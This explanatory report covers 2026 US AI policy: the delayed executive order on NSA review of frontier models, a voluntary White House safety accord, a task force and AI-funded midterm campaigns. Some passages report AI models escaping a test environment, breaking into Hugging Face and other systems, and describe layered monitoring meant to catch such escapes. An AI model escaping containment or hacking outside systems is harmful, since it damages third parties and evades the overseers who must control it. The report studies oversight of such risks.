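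The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. On Friday he told Politico that he had "many" concerns. He said he had heard some from others, but "I was also seeing the concerns myself" (Burns, Miller and Haslett, in *Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*).

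### Who spoke to Trump, and who denies it

Sacks's part is the best documented. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) relies on a senior White House official and two other people, all unnamed. It reports that Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week and that officials expected him to support it. He began to object on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling anybody, "his own staff included", in the official's words.

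Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and repeated his usual arguments about China and about voluntary review becoming mandatory. He also warned that the rules could delay even small updates to existing models, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Oninvest, a business news site. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

The Post and Semafor both partly credited Musk and Zuckerberg for the withdrawal. Semafor's unnamed sources added that the three men found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios reported only that all three had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

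Musk called the Post's account false. "I still don't know what was in that executive order", he wrote, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg and Trump had talked only afterwards. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report published by Gulf News, includes both denials.

Axios' version is compatible with the denials if Trump made up his mind early on Thursday and took the other two calls later that morning, but the Post's version contradicts the denials. Musk and Zuckerberg had reason to deny killing a safety measure that most voters would have liked, and White House staff, whose ceremony had just fallen through, had reason to blame outsiders. Sacks probably made the decisive call, but the evidence does not establish that either Musk or Zuckerberg changed Trump's mind.

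### Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft stood

OpenAI supported the outline of the order. A week before the ceremony, its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Anthropic welcomed the version Trump signed in June as "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". Politico, Axios and Semafor do not report what Anthropic thought of the May draft.

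They do not report a view from Google or Microsoft either. Both companies had agreed on 5 May to let CAISI test their models, so they presumably did not object to government testing as such. Their wider positions were clearer by August, according to a Chinese account, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wanted an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary safety audits. Microsoft had joined Meta and Nvidia in a coalition that opposed early restrictions on open models.

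Supporters of the order could still want to change it. Three people told Politico that industry officials had asked for the government's access period to be 14 days instead of 90. One person said industry had also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. That request makes some sense because the NSA has no tradition of regulating software companies. Politico did not say which companies had made either request.

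### How the order came back

Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, revived the order with Bessent and Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which also relies on unnamed officials and people in the industry. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models would only get more powerful and that it could not put off a decision forever.

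Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept 30 days and gave his approval that night. Aides finished the text on Tuesday morning, and he signed it in private that day, without the chief executives, after a 12-day delay.

Bessent wanted a quick decision partly because he hoped to discuss a similar framework with China, and those talks had to wait until the administration had settled its own policy.

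Sacks praised the signed order the day it came out. He wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme and so could not become an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The shelved draft had the same clause.

### What Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to do

Most of the order was about the government's own defences. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. It also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including access to frontier models where appropriate. The attorney general was directed to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

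The Treasury had 30 days to work with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Without one, several companies may scan the same program and send its maintainers duplicate or mistaken reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the repairs.

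The part that caused the quarrel is Section 3, on frontier models. It gave the agencies 60 days to design a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building passes that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
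3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as infrastructure operators, who get the model early.

The definition of a covered frontier model depends only on cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking would fall outside it, even if it could help somebody make a biological weapon or if it manipulated children. Many of the populists were worried about the manipulation of children. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded ten days after the signing that broader AI safety was not the main focus of the policy.

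The June order does not require a developer to change a model, delay it or tell anyone else, even if the NSA finds that it has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into power stations. The May draft had the same gap. The gap results from making the system voluntary, because a president who will not claim the power to stop a release can do little more than advise.

The clause Sacks praised is narrower than he suggested. Under it, nothing "in this section" may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This prevents officials from basing a licensing system on Section 3, but it does not stop Congress from creating one or an agency from using its existing powers under another law. Commerce sent Anthropic an export-control letter ten days later.

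### Thirty days before what?

The order that the White House issued lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". Many accounts, including WIRED's, instead say that the government gets a model 30 days before its public release. The leaked draft also counted its 90 days back from the planned release to trusted partners.

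Suppose a developer finishes the flaw-finding model on 1 September and plans to give it to a hospital network on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government's 30 days are in September. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the two-month period that follows, when trusted partners have the model and the public does not. It also does not specify what happens if a developer has no trusted partners and releases the model directly to the public, though the 30 days would presumably come before the release.

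This slightly strengthens the opponents' worry about delay, because a covered model might reach the public much later than 30 days after the government first saw it. But "up to" means a developer can offer just a week, and Anthropic had already released Mythos in stages without any order. The framework that agencies later wrote may describe the timing differently, but outsiders cannot check while it remains secret.

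### How much changed between May and June?

Cai (2026) published the seven-page draft in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* the day after the cancellation. The comparison below uses the full text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

| | Leaked draft, May 2026 | Signed order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
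| Commerce Department's role in designing the process | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides what counts as a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | Same |
| Basis for the decision | Cyber abilities, on a classified benchmark | Same |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Same |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer together with government | Same |
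| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury leads, within 30 days | Same |
| Deadline for the benchmark and framework | 60 days | Same |
| Licensing | Section 3 does not authorise it | Same |
| Consequence of a bad result | None | None |

The remaining differences are matters of drafting, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government". Lennett (2026) called the two versions nearly identical.

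The change for Commerce is small. The director of NIST already answered to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who now has a formal right to be consulted when agencies design the process. But the NSA does not have to consult Commerce when it decides whether a model is covered, and the order does not mention CAISI.

### Why did Trump withdraw it?

One unnamed source told Axios that Trump withdrew the order mainly because he "just hates regulation", and that it was "just something doomers wanted". His record fits this explanation well. But he had let his staff prepare the order for weeks and invite the press and chief executives, and he signed almost the same text 12 days after withdrawing it. His dislike of regulation helps explain why a late phone call could sway him, but not why he changed his mind on 21 May and again on 1 June.

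Lobbying explains the timing better. Trump said publicly that the order might cause America to lose its lead over China, and Sacks had reportedly just made the same argument to him. The only large change in the text was one that industry had requested. Industry wanted 76 days removed and got 60.

Commerce and the intelligence agencies had also been arguing about who should test models. The June text added the commerce secretary, which suggests that somebody wanted to settle part of that argument. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead on software flaws when CISA and NIST normally do that work. However, the June order left the clearinghouse with the Treasury and the final decision with the NSA. If these disputes had caused the withdrawal, the revised version would probably have given one of those powers to another agency.

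The draft had several defects. It did not say what would happen after a bad test result. The industry source also wondered whether giving a model to Washington for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Ninety days was also long for an industry that releases models every few weeks. The June order changed only the length of this period, though shortening it also makes the problem with allies less serious. Trump spoke of "many" concerns, so either his aides talked him out of most of them or they were never really about the wording.

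Scheduling may also have contributed. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly due to chief executives who could not come at a day's notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send more junior people. Trump had wanted a public event with the heads of the industry around him, so a thin turnout would have made it easier to postpone.

The most likely account combines these explanations. Sacks gave a president who was already suspicious of regulation an argument about China, on a morning when the ceremony was looking disappointing, and the 90 days were the easiest part to attack. Comparing the texts supports this account, but it only shows what Trump's aides had to give up to get his signature, which may not be what bothered him in May.

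### What each camp gained

Commentators disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle by delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed" (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) agreed that the core of the draft, including classified government review of frontier models, "survived intact". According to the headline of *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accelerationists "still rule the roost".

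They were comparing the June order with different starting points. The order gave Sacks little beyond 60 days compared with the draft, but nearly everything compared with the drug-style approval discussed in early May. He had won most of that before his call on 21 May, because the draft was already voluntary by 8 May. The call therefore achieved less than it seemed to that day.

Bessent and Wiles got most of what they wanted, namely a regular way for the government to see dangerous models early and a clearinghouse under the Treasury. Bessent defended the voluntary approach to reporters the next day, according to FedScoop. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth may have been less satisfied. A Politico report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, placed him in a separate faction that wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because it feared foreign adversaries would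 use them as weapons. That position is hard to reconcile with his department's other complaints about oversight, and the source is again anonymous. His department did get the decisive role in classifying models, through the NSA.

The populists gained almost nothing from the order. It required neither testing nor approval, and it ignored most of the harms that had drawn people to their movement. It did give them an official admission that the strongest models could threaten national security, which they could quote when they asked for more.

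The largest AI companies did well because they avoided licensing and gained both a say in who gets their models early and a channel to the officials who would otherwise have to improvise in a crisis. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) presents the order as a way for the White House to put off harder decisions about rules. The delay also suited most of these companies.

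### What the agencies delivered

The administration unveiled the clearinghouse first, in July, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House said the clearinghouse was already receiving information about flaws and deciding which to fix first, CyberScoop reported. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Providers of open-source software, which many companies build on, are also taking part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

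The order's weak points are money and staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order also called for faster hiring of security specialists through a programme named Tech Force, which had hired ten people in all by early June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

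The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, and CBS News reported the confirmation two days later in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, so the White House could have published the rest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

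Cairncross's office showed the framework to more than ten companies on 4 August. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may have been less final than the White House had announced. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick shared the work, with no single official in charge.

At that meeting, according to two people who were there, Trump's advisers said the government would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for the time being. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption, which does not appear in the order. It is hard to defend on security grounds, because developers cannot recall open models, and defenders most need to see those with strong hacking abilities early. The exemption makes more sense as a concession to Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and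 to Sacks, who had worried about what a review system would do to open models. Sacks may have gained more from the exemption than from the cut to 30 days.

The framework's secrecy drew complaints from several groups. Five Democratic senators asked the White House which standards it used to evaluate models. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked it to publish the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews, so the largest companies knew rules that their challengers did not. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept AI's most consequential results on "institutional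 faith".

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on known tests, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. This does not apply to the deadlines, the method of choosing trusted partners or a developer's right to dispute a decision, since publishing those would reveal nothing about hacking.

### Which models has the government reviewed?

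The order does not require the NSA to publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell which models it has classed as covered. Companies and the press have reported reviews of Fable 5 before its launch and of other top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These reviews would probably have happened without the order, since CAISI had its own agreements with all three companies.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a release that followed the order's pattern. 高 reports that at the end of June the company limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved those users one by one. Under the order's plan, developers and officials would choose the partners together, but in this case the officials seem to have had a veto.

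Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of "soft compliance". She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. The treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June supports her view. But both cases came before the framework was ready, so they are better evidence of what officials do without an agreed procedure than of how the framework works.

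The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the voluntary system could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The exemption for open models has already narrowed the system. A developer that remembers what happened to Anthropic may well cooperate, but the reason would be the export-control letter rather than anything in Executive Order 14409.

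## How did the White House come to a voluntary accord in September 2026?

The June order covered what officials see of a model before its developer releases it, but not how companies run their own laboratories, where OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Trump and six companies signed an accord on that subject on 29 September, two weeks after he had called the danger a hoax. The accord contains almost nothing that he had ruled out, so it is less of a reversal than it looks.

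### Two weeks of statements

On Saturday 12 September the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded on the Sunday talk shows. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that some members were urging him to cancel the House recess and pass a law on AI safeguards. Johnson said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". He said he would recall the House "if we had a solution", but that the companies disagreed about what the safeguards should be and knew more about the technology than Congress did. He proposed a meeting between Trump, members of Congress and the company heads. He also pointed out that the companies could halt their work at any time, much as Sacks had argued the night before.

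Trump took a harder line in a series of Truth Social posts on Monday 14 September. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". According to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026), he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Sacks's answer is that they want rules their rivals can't follow.

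Within a week Trump had also promised to create an "AI Force" and appoint a new AI czar. On 21 September he was still dismissing the idea of robots attacking people, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). On 24 September, unnamed sources told reporters that the meeting Johnson wanted would take place on the 29th. By then the House had left Washington until after the midterms. ABC News' *Trump, House Speaker Johnson expected to meet with tech CEOs on AI* (2026) quotes Johnson describing the agenda as the companies' responsibility for safety and "what role, if any, the government has to play".

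On the day of the signing, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and others. Trump then took questions on the driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. He called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). When a reporter asked why the public should trust these companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

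Trump could sign the accord without retracting anything he had written on the 14th, because he had rejected new rules and the accord imposed none. The same day, he signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

### Why did the White House act?

The White House did not immediately respond when ABC News asked about the meeting. The Axios, Reuters and Roll Call reports on the signing give no official reason for its timing, so any explanation rests on circumstantial evidence.

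House Speaker Mike Johnson's part is the clearest. He told reporters after the lunch that he had "urged this meeting for weeks" (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). He had a reason to want it, since he had sent the House home while some members were asking for a vote. In the same remarks, he argued that much of what congressional working groups wrote about AI in 2024 was already obsolete. This explains why there was a meeting, but not why Trump agreed to sign something.

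The summer's security incidents evidently influenced the text of the accord, in which the companies promised to work to stop their models from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents, and that Anthropic alone had reported four. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in by late July, so the incidents don't explain why Trump waited until the end of September.

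The midterms were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Data centres were probably the more pressing electoral problem for Republicans. Trump defended the centres in the same appearance, promising that technology companies would make "massive contributions" to the places where they build.

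Trump may also have wanted to please donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord for his company, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. But Trump opposed regulation anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the donation influenced him.

The accord may also have been meant to take pressure off Congress. Earlier on the 29th, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory testing bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected. According to Roll Call, he said that the bill gave the Commerce Department and a new safety board too much authority, and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. A signed accord made it easier to argue that something was already being done, though Roll Call does not report Cruz making that argument.

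The simplest explanation is that Johnson needed an answer for his members, Republicans needed one for voters, and the accord provided both without compromising Trump's policy. This is an inference from the timing, and an insider's account could still prove it wrong.

### What the companies promised

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Reports from December list Musk's company as SpaceX, xAI's parent. Bezos attended the lunch, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed.

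Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
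3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

If a model under test escapes its confined environment and reaches the internet, the first layer should detect it. If nobody notices because an engineer has switched off an alarm, the second layer should discover that the alarm is off. The auditor should find out whether such lapses are common, and the directors should hear about them even if the chief executive doesn't want them to.

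A directors' committee that heard directly from safety staff might have made a difference at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (summarised in Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Such a committee would have been more likely to hear those warnings, though it might have ignored them too.

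The accord is broader than the government's other efforts in two ways. The June order applies to models based only on their cyber abilities, while the accord also addresses biological and chemical threats. The accord also applies during training, so it covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which testing just before release would be too late to prevent.

It is much weaker in other ways. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. None of the four layers involves a government test, and nobody outside the company can hold a model back. The directors make the final decision, and their independence varies by company. Zuckerberg, for instance, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him.

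Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a security assessment company sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so it would profit if the accord required accreditation. Her concern is still valid, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Safety advocates made the same complaint about Anthropic's draft bill.

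Johnson had said on 13 September that the companies could not agree on safeguards. The six companies seem to have resolved this by signing only what the least willing of them could accept. The accord's board committee resembles what Zuckerberg had announced for Meta in August. Its outside evaluator resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but without the employee-like access. The accord omits Amodei's limits on the pace of development, which Zuckerberg would have been very unlikely to accept.

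They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law, so at these meetings they can probably discuss how to test a model but not how long to keep one off the market.

### Does securities law give the accord force?

Scott Kupor and other officials believe that it does, and told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to boards have "severe securities law implications" that rival traditional government oversight. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's work on AI, presumably knows securities law well, because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020.

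Federal law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to the value of their shares. For example, a company could mislead them by saying that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls without saying that the auditor found them broken. If the truth comes out and the share price falls, investors can sue for their losses and the SEC can bring its own case. An auditor's report to the board would make such a case easier to prove, because the directors could not say they hadn't known.

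State corporate law adds another risk. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can be liable if they make no real effort to monitor a serious risk or deliberately ignore warnings about it. This doctrine is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case there. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors under the doctrine for failing to oversee aircraft safety. A judge let the case go ahead, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

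Some lawyers' views support Kupor. In Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits*, attorneys at the law firm Akerman cite a class action against the online lender Upstart as a sign that shareholders as well as regulators now examine what companies say about AI. The SEC's enforcement chief has said the agency's lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

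Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, by attorneys at the same firm, is more cautious about directors. It says that no final Delaware decision has yet applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance, though it suggests that older cases show how a court might do so. Both Akerman articles make Kupor's theory plausible but do not test it, since they appeared before the accord and concern companies' use of AI in general.

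His claim has bigger problems than the lack of precedent. Securities law mainly punishes false or misleading statements, and none of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* that silence alone does not break the main rule against securities fraud. A developer could leave a bad report with its board, say nothing about it to investors, and often be safe from a fraud suit, although the SEC can still act if a listed company omits something it was obliged to report.

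Anthropic's candour about risk also gives it a defence against investors. In its leaked prospectus, the company warns prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who had read that would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the danger, but the warning does nothing to help people who never bought the shares.

The main weakness of relying on securities law is that it protects investors. A hospital has no claim under it if a rogue model wrecks its systems, and that harm matters in an investor's suit only if it reduces the value of the shares. A reckless release that makes money might never lead to a suit. The companies are also exposed to different degrees. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are listed and have to report regularly to the public. OpenAI was still private when it signed and had postponed its listing,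 so far fewer people could sue it as shareholders.

Speaking for Warner's bill on the day of the signing, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of their shares instead. He expects investors to reward companies that move fast, whereas Kupor expects them to punish unsafe ones. Investors will do both to some extent, but a company gains from speed at once, while a securities suit comes years later, if at all.

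So the officials are right that an audit makes it riskier for a company to lie about safety. But they exaggerate when they compare an audit to a regulator, which could demand information the company would rather not reveal and set a standard it had to meet.

The companies' promises may have more effect under consumer-protection laws like those eight attorneys general used to sue OpenAI in October. If a company publicly promised independent audits and then did not arrange them, the FTC and the states would have another argument against it.

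### The task force and its deadlines

Trump announced what he called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Clayton and the FTC's chairman were to lead it, with the vice president, the defence secretary, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Sacks among its members. Reports differ on the leaders' titles. Curi called Kupor a co-chair two days after the announcement. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) described Clayton as the chair, and Kupor, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs.

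On the day of the signing, Trump had mentioned a possible ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The task force's job, at least so far, is instead to write a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should be responsible for.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, treats this as the start of the 120 days, which would make the report due around 12 February 2027. At the meeting, members also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. Sacks co-chairs the council and Zuckerberg is a member, so two opponents of federal power over model releases will help judge how dangerous the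 models are.

Kupor told Curi that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, but that it was too early to know. Such a plan would suit Huang, who wants government to regulate products rather than models, but some agency would still have to take charge of general-purpose models.

The accord had no dates in it, and in early November the administration still had not explained how it would check compliance. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on some. The White House's statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reproduces in part, sets two deadlines:

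- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how and when it plans to put its technical controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary, and as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies may also hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist, even though auditors need a standard to judge a company against. Because the standards are internal, each company could write its own, and a clean audit at one might mean less than a critical audit at another.

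Anthropic and OpenAI have less to do than the other companies, because both already had outside evaluators by November. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so those arrangements may count. The task force will have to write its report within about two weeks of the January deadline. It will know which controls exist on paper but have almost no evidence of whether they work.

### How the accord compares with what each camp wanted

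On the day of the signing, one mandatory alternative was a bill from Warner that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call. Warner had earlier proposed a compulsory review by the NSA, but he called the new bill "as pared down as possible".

| | Humans First letter, May | Warner's bill, 29 September | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, by executive order | Mandatory, by statute | None |
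| Who sets the standards | Government | AI Safety Board | The companies |
| Government access before release | Testing and vetting | At least 45 days | None |
| Reporting incidents to the government | Not covered | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | Not among the four layers |
| Government approval before release | Yes | Not mentioned in Roll Call's account | No |

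Opponents of regulation came closest to getting what they wanted. According to Basu, Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Two weeks earlier, he had told them to look after safety themselves, and they had now signed a promise to do so. Huang, sitting next to Trump, said trust and innovation were "not in conflict".

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He had persuaded his competitors to accept outside evaluators, at least in principle, but he had also wanted a speed limit and a law. By signing, he let Johnson and Sacks say that even the industry's most worried chief executive accepted self-regulation. Refusing would have left Anthropic isolated again, a few months after the government shut down its main products.

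Security officials gained little new from the accord. It gives them no access to models, though the June framework and CAISI's agreements still do. If a company's model hacks a bank, the company has to tell its own directors, but none of the four layers requires it to tell the Treasury. Bessent did get a seat on the task force. He had also hoped to discuss a similar framework with Beijing, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

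Populists had already rejected self-policing in May, arguing that the companies could not be trusted. Neither Axios nor Reuters quotes Bannon or anyone from Humans First in its report on the signing. On 13 September Amy Kremer, who chairs the group, had asked for "guardrails" to protect children, workers and national security while ensuring that China did not win the race, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Her request was milder than the letter's demand for government approval, but the accord's first layer still does not list harm to children or job losses among its risks.

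In a Washington Post article published on the day of the signing, Josh Hawley called for mandatory pre-release testing on national security grounds. He held his hearing on rogue agents the next day. Thom Tillis doubted that one meeting could settle the matter, but he thought it might begin a process leading to some form of certification, like the international standards for quality management.

In the accord, the companies and Trump accept that Congress or regulators might one day have good reason to make its measures compulsory, Roll Call reported. Sacks praised the accord, although he had spent the summer warning that voluntary schemes turn into compulsory ones. He may have judged that a law requiring internal controls would be much less burdensome than one requiring government tests.

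## What did the 2026 elections change in Congress?

The White House accord left it to Congress to make any of the companies' promises compulsory. Five weeks after the signing, Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). From January they will chair the committees and decide which bills come to a vote. But they will not have the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill they pass.

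### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election.

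Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Two former House members founded it: Brad Carson, a Democrat who also leads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not go to elections. That condition matters less if the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on lobbying and staff and save other donors' money for campaigns.

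Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so a Republican candidate doesn't have to accept help from a committee that also supports Democrats.

Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California. It aimed them mainly at state elections because state legislators were writing most of the country's AI laws. Totals for congressional races therefore exclude most of Meta's spending.

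### Why so few advertisements were about AI

Super PACs can advertise on any subject, and they usually pick the one that will hurt their target most. The super PAC network Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, the New York politician who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Its ads attacked his old job at Palantir and the company's work for immigration authorities, although a Palantir co-founder had helped fund the network.

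Leading the Future would have struggled to win votes by arguing against stricter AI regulation, because majorities in both parties want more regulation. Public First's position is more popular, but voters ranked AI last of 13 issues in September, so the group also had reason to campaign on other issues.

The message about AI is meant for politicians, who can look up who paid for an advertisement. Sledge says the AI networks copied their method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. A committee raises a huge sum, spends it against candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and rewards allies in both parties. If this works, legislators avoid offending the industry, and voters may never learn that the spending was about AI rules.

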